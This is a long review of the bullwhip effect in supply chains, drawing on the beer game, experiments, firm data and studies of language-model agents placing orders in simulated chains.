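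The buyer has good reasons to order in batches. Procter & Gamble estimated that processing each customer invoice cost it between $35 and $75, according to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review, and a full truck costs much less per case than a half-empty one. The same article reports that General Electric had cut the typical cost of processing an order from $50 to $5 by purchasing electronically. In the standard formula for the cheapest batch size, the batch grows with the square root of the fixed cost per order, so that saving would justify batches about a third as large.

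When many buyers share a supplier, the timing of their orders matters more than the size of their batches. Lee and colleagues derive the variance for buyers who all order on the same day, buyers who order on random days, and buyers who spread their orders as evenly as possible over the cycle. Here are the results for buyers like the shop above, each selling 4 jars a day and ordering every fifth day.

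| Buyers | Average orders per day (jars) | Variance, all on the same day | Variance, random days | Variance, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1,600 | 320 | 0 |
| 23 | 92 | 33,856 | 1,472 | 96 |
| 50 | 200 | 160,000 | 3,200 | 0 |

With five staggered buyers, the supplier ships 20 jars every day and can't tell that anyone is batching. With twenty-three, a little variance remains because they can't be divided evenly among five days. If buyers order at random times, daily orders get smoother relative to the average as more buyers join. The standard deviation falls from 89 percent of average daily orders with five buyers to 28 percent with fifty. If all the buyers order on the same day, they act as one very large buyer, so the standard deviation stays at twice the average however many there are.

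Lee and colleagues consider the same-day pattern common. Many factories run their planning software on a monthly cycle and send out orders at about the same time, and some manufacturers receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week. Sales quotas also bunch orders together, because salespeople hurry to close deals before the quarter ends. Procter & Gamble responded by giving its customers regular delivery appointments spread over the week.

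Batches can also mislead a forecaster further up the chain. Suppose the shop's supplier has an L of 3 days and forecasts from a five-day average. The average always includes one order of 20, so the supplier correctly estimates demand at 4 a day and passes the orders on unchanged. With a three-day average, the estimate jumps from 0 to 6.7 when the 20 arrives, and the supplier orders 40. Three days later the estimate drops back to 0 and the rule calls for returning 20. The variance of the supplier's orders is 384, six times the variance from batching alone.

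### Shortages and discounts

Suppose a supplier has 150 units for two shops that need 100 each, and divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order what they need, each gets 75. If one shop orders 200 while the other orders 100, the first gets the 100 it needs and the other gets 50. So the other shop orders 200 too, each gets 75 again, and the supplier sees orders for 400 units when the shops need only 200.

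In the version of this game that Lee and colleagues analyse, the shops order before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce. They show that in equilibrium, where no shop can lower its expected cost by changing its order alone, each shop orders more than it would if supply were certain. The shops still limit their orders because output may be ample, and they would then have to keep everything they asked for. Free returns and easy cancellation remove that risk. Since shops inflate their orders only when demand is high enough to threaten a shortage, orders vary more than sales.

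The supplier completes the loop when it acts on the inflated figures. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and it could not tell which were real. After it lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled their orders, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars. Motorola could not meet demand for mobile phones in the Christmas seasons of 1992 and 1993, so distributors over-ordered towards the end of 1994. Motorola reported record earnings for that quarter, but its shares fell almost 10 percent when investors realised that dealers had too many phones. These accounts, from the same MIT Sloan Management Review article, rest on a personal communication from Hewlett-Packard and a magazine report about Motorola. They fit the mechanism well but include no order data to separate phantom orders from real ones.

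Dividing scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors does among its dealers, removes buyers' incentive to exaggerate their orders, but it doesn't reduce the shortage.

Discounts distort orders in a simpler way. Lee and colleagues consider a buyer whose supplier switches at random between a high and a low price. The cheapest policy has two target stock levels, a high one for when the price is low and a low one for when it is high. With targets of 100 and 30 and steady sales of 10 a week, the buyer fills up to 100 when the price is low. If the price then goes back up, the buyer orders nothing for seven weeks, then 10 a week until the next discount, when it orders 80.

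A manufacturer that runs such promotions distorts its own readings of demand, much as Volvo's marketing department did with the green cars. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb announced quarterly sales growth of 5 percent when investors had expected 13, reportedly because its trade deals in an earlier quarter had filled distributors' warehouses. In the grocery trade of the early 1990s, an estimated 80 percent of transactions between manufacturers and distributors involved buying ahead of need.

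### What "rational" means here

Lee and colleagues offer their models partly as a rival explanation of the swings in the beer game. Sterman had blamed players who overlook the beer they have already ordered. Lee and colleagues agree, from their own experience with the game, that this contributes, but point out that players who don't know the demand pattern have good reason to treat a larger order as information about demand. If people's mistakes cause the swings, training should help, but if the causes are delivery times, order costs, allocation rules and price promotions, a firm has to change those.

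In their literature review *The bullwhip effect*, Wang and Disney (2015) conclude that both rational and irrational decisions can produce amplification. They also find both explanations inadequate, because the cost assumptions behind each tend to produce amplification by themselves. The beer game charges players for stock and backlogs but nothing for changing their orders, whereas a real supplier pays for overtime, idle machines, hiring and firing. If buyers had to bear some of those costs, smoother orders might well be the rational choice. The four models therefore prove that amplification can occur without mistakes, but not that any particular firm's swings are free of them. The next section covers experiments and company data that help to separate rational causes from mistakes.

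The models imply that better reasoning alone will not stop an automated agent from amplifying swings in orders. Even a flawless optimiser would still update its forecasts, batch and exaggerate its orders, and stock up if it paid only for its own stock and shortages and saw only the orders that reached it.

### Counterparts among software agents

Long and colleagues place their language-model agents in this line of research, but the four models are about firms. The parallels below are analogies, and the theory supports them only to the extent that the same arithmetic applies to agents.

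Scheduled runs resemble order cycles. Fifty purchasing agents that all start at midnight correspond to the same-day column of the table, and staggering their start times over the day should help for the same reason that staggering orders helps retailers. Approvals can also create batches, even if the agents work continuously. If a manager approves a week of purchase requests every Friday afternoon, the supplier sees one weekly batch. Approval also adds delay, which a later section covers. Bulk tool calls correspond to full trucks. If each call to an ordering system is slow or expensive, an agent has reason to cover several days' needs in one call, and faster or cheaper calls would weaken that reason. The section on simulated supply chains covers whether language models batch their orders in practice.

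Several agents responding to one shared alert can cause more harm than retailers who order on the same day. Retailers who batch still order only what their own customers bought, so only the timing is bad, whereas agents that each try to correct the same shortage also get the total wrong. Suppose an alert reports that a service is 10 servers short, and five agents each request half the shortage. Twenty-five servers arrive, leaving a surplus of 15. Each agent then releases half the surplus, and the service is 22.5 servers short. Each agent has a gain of 0.5, but their combined gain is 2.5, which is above the limit of 2 beyond which errors grow even when each correction shows up by the next reading.

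Staggering the five agents would help only if each could see what the others had already requested. The first would then request 5 servers, the second 2.5, and so on, and after all five had acted the service would be about 0.3 of a server short.

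## Experiments with people and data from firms

A firm's order records rarely show what the buyer knew at the time, so it is hard to tell whether a swing in orders was a sensible response or a mistake. In the beer game, the organiser knows almost exactly what each player saw. Sterman collected records from 48 games, played over four years by students and business executives. Each player put $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest costs took it all. Players kept their accounts by hand, so Sterman checked them against a computer model of the game and kept only the 11 games, with 44 players, that had few errors. Teams with very high costs tended to make more bookkeeping errors, so the teams he kept performed slightly better than typical teams.

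The average team ran up costs of $2,028. As a benchmark, Sterman simulated an ordering rule with many settings and found that the best ones would have cut the cost of the same game to $204. Those settings amount to ordering up to a level of 32 cases, which is four weeks of sales at the new rate of eight a week (the factory, which waits only three weeks, orders up to 24). The rule used only information a player would have, but Sterman chose its settings by replaying a game whose demand was already fixed. No player could have known in week 5 that 32 was the right level, so some of the tenfold gap reflects missing information.

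Customer demand changed only once, yet orders and stocks oscillated in all 11 games, with an average period of 21 weeks. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Their variance was 72, compared with 13 for the retailer's orders and 1.6 for customer demand.

### The rule behind the orders

Sterman then tested whether a simple rule could reproduce what the players did. The rule is a form of *anchoring and adjustment*, in which people start from a familiar number and shift it to allow for other things. Here the anchor is the demand the player expects, and the adjustment depends on the player's stock:

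order = expected demand + a × (T − stock − w × supply line)

If the result is negative, the order is zero. As before, *a* is the gain and *w* is the share of the supply line that the player counts. Stock is cases on hand minus any backlog, and T is the target for stock plus the counted part of the supply line. Each week the player moves expected demand a fraction *k* of the way towards the latest incoming order.

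Sterman estimated these four numbers for each player. On average, *k* was 0.36, *a* was 0.26, *w* was 0.34 and *T* was 17 cases. So the typical player tried to close about a quarter of any gap each week and counted about a third of the beer already on order. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of it.

Suppose a player with these average values owes 10 cases, has 40 on order and expects to sell 8. The player counts only 13.6 of the 40 cases, so the gap is 17 + 10 − 13.6 = 13.4. The player then orders 8 cases to cover expected sales and about 3.5 to reduce the gap, for a total of between 11 and 12. Under the benchmark rule, the player would order 2, because the inventory position (40 on order minus 10 owed) is already 30.

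The fitted rule explained an average of 71 percent of the variance in a player's orders. The rules were less good at predicting which players would do badly, explaining 40 percent of the variation in costs. When Sterman replaced the players with their fitted rules, costs fell by only about 5 percent, mostly because the rules did not change their orders erratically from week to week. This small saving matters for automated agents because it shows that a formula free of human lapses can still run up nearly the same costs if it uses the players' settings.

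The averages also show that neglecting the supply line does not always cause lasting swings. With a four-week wait, *d* is 3, and the limit on the gain calculated earlier for an agent that counts nothing on order is 0.445. The average gain was 0.26, well below that limit, so the average player would overshoot and then settle if the supplier always delivered on time. In the game, though, suppliers ran out of beer, which lengthened the wait, and each stage passed its overshoot up to the next.

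Some players were far from average. One factory player closed 65 percent of the gap each week and ignored the supply line completely. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player raised production from 4 to 50, and later had 69 cases in stock. Another factory player closed 35 percent of the gap each week and counted the whole supply line. That player's distributor ordered as many as 50 cases a week, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

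### Misperceptions of feedback

Sterman calls the players' errors *misperceptions of feedback*, failures to understand how their own actions affect what happens to them later. One is ignoring the supply line, and another is underestimating the delay. By a rough estimate, players aimed to have about 8 cases on order, when even the original sales of 4 a week required 16.

Players also blamed outside events. After each game, the organisers asked them to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then fell, in some sketches to nearly zero. Few drew anything close to a flat line, and some did not believe the real figures. Many thought they would have done better with more accurate forecasts of customer demand, but a player who ignores the supply line would over-order even with a perfect forecast.

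The mistake is understandable, because orders at the factory did rise and fall, and only the retailer could see that customers were not the cause. An automated agent that reads only its incoming orders cannot determine how many of them were caused by its own late deliveries.

Sterman does not think that real managers forget what they have on order. He suggests that the equivalent problem in the economy occurs when many competitors each have goods or projects under way and nobody can see the total, as in commercial construction. The five agents in the previous section had this problem too when each requested servers for the same shortage.

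### Known demand and visible stocks

As Lee and colleagues pointed out, Sterman's players did not know the pattern of customer demand. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that uncertainty by telling 44 business students, in 11 teams, that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases a week, each whole number equally likely. This stayed written on the board throughout. The beer game has none of the other three operational causes, so the best policy here is to pass on each order unchanged once stocks have reached the right level.

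The variance of orders rose at 27 of the 33 links between stages. An extra case in stock reduced a player's order by 0.24 cases on average, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. All 44 players gave less weight to their supply line than to their stock. So mistakes alone can produce the bullwhip effect, as rational decisions can.

Croson and Donohue also ran a less formal version with logistics professionals. Of the 16 whose results they kept, 15 underweighted the supply line. But the variance of orders grew by a factor of 2.3 from retailer to factory, compared with 5.4 for the students. Many of the professionals already knew the game, so their better results may not come from experience at work.

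A second group of 44 students played the same game with a chart showing the current stock or backlog at all four stages.

| Role | Variance of orders, own stock visible | Variance of orders, all stocks visible | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

The two stages furthest from the customer got nearly all the benefit. (The distributor's reduction may be nearer 40 percent, because other figures in the article imply a lower starting variance.) Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players still made the underlying error of underweighting their supply lines. Croson and Donohue suggest that the chart helped by letting distributors and manufacturers anticipate their customers' orders. They infer that a firm should start by sharing the retailer's stock data with the manufacturer,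 although they did not test sharing in one direction only.

The evidence for an overall benefit is weaker than the table suggests. If sharing had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5.6 percent of the time, just above the conventional cut-off of 5 percent. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, repeated the comparison with 260 students in Dallas, while a partner team tested 224 in Wisconsin. With sharing, the median variance fell from 20.5 to 17.6 in Dallas and from 30.9 to 19.8 in Wisconsin, but only the Wisconsin result was statistically significant. A few players placed orders so large that the average variances ran into the thousands. Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication. All these tests treat players on the same team as independent, although their orders affect one another, which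 probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Not trusting the other players

Players may over-order because they expect their teammates to make mistakes. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) call this *coordination risk*, which arises when a result depends on several people's decisions and nobody can be certain what rule the others will follow.

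To test the idea, they made the game almost trivial. Customers ordered exactly four cases every week, everyone knew this, and the figure stayed on every screen. All stages started with no stock and with four cases at each step of the supply line. If every player had ordered four cases a week, the team's cost would have been zero.

None of the ten teams kept to this. Even without the two most extreme teams, the factory's largest weekly order averaged 215 cases. Before anything unusual had happened to them, 72 percent of the players ordered something other than four cases, and most of these ordered more. Some later said they had wanted a small reserve in case a teammate made a mistake. But the supplier had no stock either, so even a small extra order left it with a backlog.

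Three further versions changed what players knew, who their partners were, or how much stock they started with.

| Version | Median standard deviation of orders | Median gain | Median share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand announced | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Demand and best ordering rule announced | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| As above, with three automated partners | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
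| Demand announced, 12 cases in stock at the start | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The third version is the closest to a person working among automated agents. Each player knew that software would handle the other three roles and follow the best rule exactly. The 1.7 figure covers only the human players. Their incoming orders never varied, so they are best compared with the retailers in the other versions. The retailers' median was 3.9 when only demand was announced and 2.5 when the rule was announced too. The difference between 2.5 and 1.7 could easily be due to chance. Even with software following the best rule in every other role, only nine of the 40 people ordered four cases every week.

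None of the changes significantly increased the share of the supply line that players counted. Players in the second and third versions were also about as likely as before to depart from four cases unprompted. Croson and colleagues think the improvement came mainly from a lower gain. They compare the players to drivers, who have to brake hard when following an erratic car closely but can ease off when they have more room. The drop in gain fits this explanation, but the statistical evidence for it is marginal.

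The equation for a partly counted supply line shows why such a drop would matter. When deliveries take four weeks, a player with a gain of 0.47 who counts 8 percent of the supply line is just inside the stable range. If deliveries take five weeks, the swings grow. For a player with a gain of 0.28 who counts 10 percent, the swings would grow only if the delay increased by four weeks.

Distrust is only one possible explanation. Announcing the best rule told players both what to do and what their teammates knew, and no version of the experiment separated the two. Croson and colleagues acknowledge that starting with 12 cases would help in any chain where shortages make the swings worse, whatever the players thought of one another. Whatever the explanation, the median team cost fell from $9,151 to $1,890, even with the cost of holding the extra stock. This result depends on backlogs costing twice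 as much as holding stock, and it might reverse for goods that spoil.

### People working alone

Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, studied single decision-makers managing a stock, and varied the delay and strength of the feedback from their decisions. Croson and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that people still underweighted the supply line. Coordination risk cannot explain this neglect, because the participants had no partners who could be unreliable.

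Practice may not prevent these errors either. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman had people manage a simulated market repeatedly. Average performance improved with practice, but more complex feedback hurt experienced players just as much as beginners. If the same is true of an automated agent, good average results in a simple loop would be weak evidence that it could cope with longer delays or stronger feedback.

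### Looking for the effect in real industries

Laboratory games leave out much of what real firms deal with, including overtime, long-term contracts and thousands of different products. Sterman compared his results with US industrial production from 1947 to 1987. The standard deviation of output around its long-term trend was 6.2 percent for consumer goods, 6.3 percent for intermediate goods and 10 percent for materials. Swings were larger far from the consumer, as in the game, but almost all the increase came between intermediate goods and materials.

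Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, compared the variance of production with the variance of sales in monthly data on US industries to look for amplification. Wholesale industries amplified demand, but retail industries generally did not, nor did most manufacturing industries. Manufacturers also did not face substantially more volatile demand than retailers, contrary to what one would expect from the beer game.

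Cachon and colleagues studied 75 industries and found that 39 amplified swings in demand in the unadjusted figures. The count rose to 61 when they removed seasonal variation.

The same firm can appear to either smooth or amplify changes in sales, depending on whether seasonal variation is counted. A hypothetical toymaker expects to sell 60 crates in each of the first three quarters and 220 in the fourth, so it plans to make 100 every quarter. The seasonal variance is 4,800 for sales and zero for production. Sales also vary unpredictably around the plan, with a variance of 100, and the firm overreacts, so its production varies around the plan with a variance of 200. The bullwhip ratio is 200 ÷ 4,900, or about 0.04, with seasonal variation included, and 200 ÷ 100, or 2, with it removed.

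Someone deciding how large a factory to build needs the first ratio. The second is more useful for judging how an ordering agent reacts to what it reads, because the toymaker planned its smooth response to Christmas long in advance. An agent could also look steady over a full year because somebody gave it a good seasonal schedule, and still overreact to every surprise.

### Firm by firm

Industry totals can also hide amplification within firms. Suppose two shops each sell 10 jars a week. One orders 20 jars in odd weeks and the other does so in even weeks. Each shop's orders have a variance of 100, but their combined orders always total 20. Cachon and colleagues recognised this problem and called for data on individual firms.

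Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008 and found that for 65 percent of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers. When they grouped the companies into 31 industries, the average company amplified swings in demand in 26 industries with seasonal variation included and in 30 without it. Industry totals had therefore hidden a good deal of amplification.

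On average, the variance in orders exceeded the variance in demand by a modest 15.8 percent, and the median was 6.7 percent. The average corresponds to a bullwhip ratio of roughly 1.16, well below what was found in the laboratory. In Croson and Donohue's first experiment, wholesalers' orders had 1.73 times the variance of retailers' orders. But companies differed widely. Only 24 percent had an effect between half and twice the average, so a case study of one firm is a poor guide to the rest, particularly since researchers are more likely to write up firms with dramatic swings.

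The length of the accounting period may explain some of the difference from the laboratory. Bray and Mendelson used quarterly figures, which cannot show swings that cancel out within three months. For example, the shop in the previous section that ordered every fifth day had the same total in every five-day period. Quarterly data could likewise miss large swings caused by an automated agent that adjusts orders or capacity every few minutes.

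Bray and Mendelson also separated demand changes by how far ahead firms knew about them. With seasonal effects removed, changes known less than a quarter ahead accounted for 51 percent of the amplification, and changes known more than three quarters ahead accounted for another 30 percent. Managers reacting to sudden changes in demand, as in the beer game, therefore explain only part of the amplification in firms.

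In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm should amplify swings in demand if having the wrong amount of stock is expensive enough compared with having the wrong production capacity. Their data cover individual firms but don't link buyers to suppliers, so the data cannot show whether swings grow from one company to the next, as they do in the beer game.

Croson and Donohue suggest that the persistence of human error strengthens the case for automated ordering. Average amplification among the companies did fall by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008, and companies were installing software to track and share inventory data in the later period. But the company figures do not record whether a person or a program placed each order, so they cannot establish that software caused the decline.

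## Language-model agents in simulated supply chains

In supply-chain games, human players amplify swings in demand even when they know how customers will behave. Researchers have since had language models play, and wherever they compared the two, the agents' orders also varied more than customer demand. Some agents did this because they gave too little weight to goods already on order, while others tracked those goods but still ordered in needless batches. In two of the studies, faults in the surrounding software contributed to the problem.

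### Four agents in the beer game

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) reused the demand pattern from Croson and Donohue's experiment, in which customers order 0 to 8 cases a week. They tested two standard language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. For each model, a team of four copies played 32 games of 20 weeks each.

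Each game has three links between neighbouring stages, so 32 games have 96. If the variance of orders were as likely to fall as to rise at each link, about 48 links would show a rise. For every model, the count was high enough that it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Jiang and colleagues put the growth in variance along the chain at 74 to 82 percent. Their sign test treats the three links in a game as independent, but each stage reacts to the orders of the one below, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

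The table compares the agents with the students in Katok and Hyndman's replication and its partner study. None of these players could see the other stages' stock.

| Players | Mean variance of orders | Median variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 29.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 31.4 | 13.9 |
| Students in Dallas | 8,434 | 20.5 |
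| Students in Wisconsin | 1,148 | 30.9 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents were far steadier than people. The mean variances support this, but a few students who placed enormous orders account for most of the difference. The medians are much closer, and GPT-4.1's is higher than the Dallas students'. The agents' median variances were roughly two to three and a half times the variance of customer demand, which is 6.7 in this game.

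Models have missed the human extremes in other experiments too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 standard models on nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect found in people, but their answers were spread differently and often lacked the extremes. The beer game was among the hardest experiments to reproduce, partly because agents far from the customer could destabilise the chain even when those nearer the customer responded sensibly. A simulated chain is therefore a poor guide to how badly a human team might do, though this matters less for predicting how the software itself will behave.

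Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the agents neglected their supply lines. An agent that counts everything on order should reduce its next order as much for an extra case on order as for an extra case in stock. In every team they tried, the agents reduced it less for the case on order, the same bias Croson and Donohue found in students. Jiang and colleagues report the statistical significance of this result but not how much weight the agents gave to goods on order, so readers can't compare it with the one-third that Sterman's players counted.

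The instructions may have contributed. The system prompt tells each agent to decide solely from its demand, inventory, backlog and arriving deliveries. This list omits orders the supplier has yet to ship, so an agent that followed it strictly would ignore part of its supply line. The prompts that Jiang and colleagues print also don't mention the range of customer demand. If the agents did not know that range, they had some reason to treat a large order as evidence about customer demand.

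Better models helped most when every stage used one. Replacing all four standard agents with reasoning agents cut the chain's total cost by 35 percent for the DeepSeek models and 12 percent for the GPT models. Upgrading only the retailer made the chain's orders somewhat steadier. Upgrading only the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer lowered that stage's own cost but raised the chain's total cost. Jiang and colleagues call this self-interested behaviour. However, the game assigns each agent the goal of minimising its own cost, so the result may reflect that goal more than any disposition of the model. A firm that upgrades one ordering agent and checks only that agent's costs could miss higher costs elsewhere in the chain.

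### One good order and a series of orders

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent that gets a single order right also manages a stock well, using five standard models. The single-order task is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller buys stock for one day and throws away whatever is left. When the profit margin is high, running out costs more than throwing goods away, so the seller should order more than average demand. People tend to order too close to the average, a bias called mean anchoring.

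Suppose average demand is 100 and the best order is 140. An anchoring score of 0 means the agent orders 140, and a score of 1 means it orders 100. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4, equivalent to an order of 124. GPT-4o scored close to 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, equivalent to an order of 85, so it adjusted in the wrong direction from the average. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. The models were less prone than people to chase demand, which means ordering more today because yesterday was busy.

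In the beer game, all five models amplified demand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite amplified it most. The newsvendor task cannot be used to test whether an agent accounts for orders it has placed but not yet received, because no deliveries are pending and no stock carries over to the next day.

Gemini's two amplification scores were 19.2 and 28.6. Zhao and colleagues divide standard deviations, whereas the bullwhip ratio is a ratio of variances, so by their formula a score of 19.2 corresponds to a variance ratio of about 370. Their results table also lists beer game stockout rates above 1, which is impossible for a share of periods. The finding that all five models amplified demand is more reliable than the exact scores.

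A third task had random delivery times. GPT-4o had the second-lowest costs in the beer game, where delivery times are fixed, but the highest in this task, at 1,090 per period compared with 332 for GPT-4.1. Qwen-2.5-72B held too much stock, nearly seven periods' worth of demand, and still ran out in 26 percent of periods. DeepSeek-V3 held too little, less than two periods' worth, and ran out in 54 percent.

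### Large orders with no reason to batch

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, adapted a supply chain from a classroom game about running a factory, with different rules from the beer game. Four agents manage a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. A company that can't fill an order loses the sale instead of owing the goods. Customers want 12 units per period, give or take 3. An order takes one period to reach the next company, and the goods take two more to arrive.

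A game lasts 12 periods. Each company starts with 24 units and $2,500, cannot borrow, and pays $1 per unit per period for storage. It can order at most one truckload of 60 units at a time and pays only the price of the goods. A company that fills less than 90 percent of its customer's orders is disqualified. The final score is the company's cash plus the purchase value of its stock, including goods in transit.

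Each decision is a new call to the model, with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments). The prompt contains the rules, the company's current state, its history over the last six periods, and the public messages the companies posted in the previous period. All four agents decide at the same time.

Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, all set to low reasoning effort. Two scripted policies served as references. The pass-through policy orders what the company's own customer has just ordered. The base-stock policy is an order-up-to rule with a smoothed forecast and a reserve of 12 units. Every set of agents played each of three demand sequences twice, once without disruption and once with a fire that destroyed the supplier's stock in period 5 and stopped its production through period 7. Each model therefore played six games and made 288 decisions.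 The table gives bullwhip ratios averaged over the three sequences.

| Agents | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire | Orders of zero, no fire | Orders of zero, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 0% | 6% |
| Base-stock | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 | 47% | 39% |
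| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 | 60% | 52% |

When language models placed the orders, the variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. A high ratio does not prove that a model reasoned badly, because the base-stock policy, a standard textbook rule, also produced a ratio of 41 at the supplier in the condition without a fire. Only DeepSeek amplified demand more than the base-stock policy at every stage in both conditions.

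DeepSeek and Luna often ordered nothing. In a typical game, the Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Those orders total 126 units, which it could have bought by ordering 10 or 11 every period.

Lee and colleagues explained batching by the fixed cost of placing an order, but the simulation had no such cost. The agents also seemed to remember what they had ordered, since one reason they gave for ordering nothing was that current stock and incoming shipments should cover demand. They apparently waited until that total looked low and then bought a large lot. This is sensible when each order carries a fixed cost, and the models may have picked up the habit from texts that assume one, but Amar did not test that explanation. An agent that counts incoming shipments can still order unevenly, keeping itself well stocked while its supplier's sales stop and start.

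The swings hardly affected customers, since the chains filled at least 94 percent of customer demand in every game. But they did hurt the companies, and the chain's total score was lower than under the scripted policies in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

Amar also looked for misconduct. The rules forbade side payments, and no agent proposed one in terms that a keyword search would catch. The program blocked at most seven of any model's 288 decisions, mostly orders that the company couldn't afford.

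### Orders that no agent decided on

In Amar's first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's produced no usable answer. DeepSeek's replies hit a 4,000-token limit, and Luna's calls exceeded the provider's limit of 20 requests a minute. The program treated each failure as an order for zero units and logged it as a broken rule, which inflated both the bullwhip ratio and the count of violations.

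Such a failure also feeds into the loop, because the next company up the chain receives no order and cannot tell whether a call crashed or demand fell. In a real business, better reasoning by the agent whose call failed would not have prevented this misreading, because it did not begin with any agent's judgement.

Amar raised the token limit to 12,000, slowed the calls and ran DeepSeek and Luna again. Luna had one failure, a badly formatted reply. DeepSeek still had seven, each time because it used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The table above uses this second round for both models. The seven missing orders are about 2 percent of DeepSeek's decisions, far too few to explain its many zeros.

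Software faults dominate the results of another study, *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025), which simulates a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer facing random customer demand for 150 days. With fixed order-up-to targets and no AI, the chain met about 11 percent of demand. When an AI-assisted manufacturer took over the retailer's ordering, which is usually a sound arrangement, the figure often fell below 5 percent. Dhar presents this as an emergent failure of collaborating AI agents.

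The detailed results suggest a simpler cause. The manufacturer ordered enough for both companies, but the program had no step for sending goods to the retailer. Stock piled up in the manufacturer's warehouse while the retailer ran out, and ordering more could not fix the shortage. Later versions tracked the inventory position incorrectly. Dhar concedes that the protocol was at fault, not the AI's strategy, which undercuts the idea of a paradox.

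The study is weak evidence about language models for two more reasons. Its baseline is a poor benchmark because it barely works, leaving 88 percent of demand unmet. And in a later experiment on a transport disruption, a Python function extracted ready-made strategies from a document and fixed rules rated them, although an AI agent supposedly devised the responses. The study does illustrate how a missing link between two agents can ruin a supply chain even when the order is right.

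### Same demand, different outcomes

Once the failed calls were under control, Amar could compare repeated games. Luna had no failed calls in either the first or second round of games with a fire. The prompts, settings and customer demand were identical, so only randomness in the model's output could make the results differ. These are the bullwhip ratios.

| Demand sequence | Retailer, first run | Retailer, second run | Factory, first run | Factory, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
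|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The retailer's ratio never changed by more than about a third, but the supplier's rose 17-fold in the first sequence and fell by 70 percent in the third. In the second round, amplification at Luna's factory was about six times as high with the fire as without it. In the first round the fire made almost no difference, although some calls failed in that round's games without a fire. Amar therefore withdraws any claim about how a particular model responds to the fire. In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the pass-through policy did at every stage, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the base-stock policy did.

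Long and colleagues define agent bullwhip as growth in this divergence, measured by the variance of each stage's order in a given week across many runs of the same chain with the same demand. The variance can grow from one stage to the next one up, or from one week to the next at the same stage. For example, if the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases in week 10 of four runs, and the wholesaler orders 6, 8, 10 and 12, the variance is 0.5 for the retailer and 5 for the wholesaler, a tenfold increase from one stage to the next.

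Long and colleagues ran the beer game 30 times with the same sequence of customer demand, using agents built on Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model. In week 15, the retailer's orders were almost the same in every run. The wholesaler's orders varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. At each stage, the differences between runs also grew over time.

### Separating demand from decisions

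In a real chain, demand varies too, which hides how much of the swing comes from the agents. Long and colleagues therefore split the variance of an order in a given week into two parts:

total variance = variance between the average orders for different demand paths + average variance among runs on the same path

For example, suppose a factory faces two equally likely demand paths, with two runs on each. It orders 8 and 12 cases in the runs on the first path, and 16 and 24 in the runs on the second. The average orders for the two paths are 10 and 20, and the demand part is the variance of those averages, 25. The variances within the paths are 4 and 16, and the decision part is their average, 10. The total variance is 35. Forecast smoothing and shared demand data mainly reduce the demand part, while the decision part would remain even if every agent knew exactly what customers wanted.

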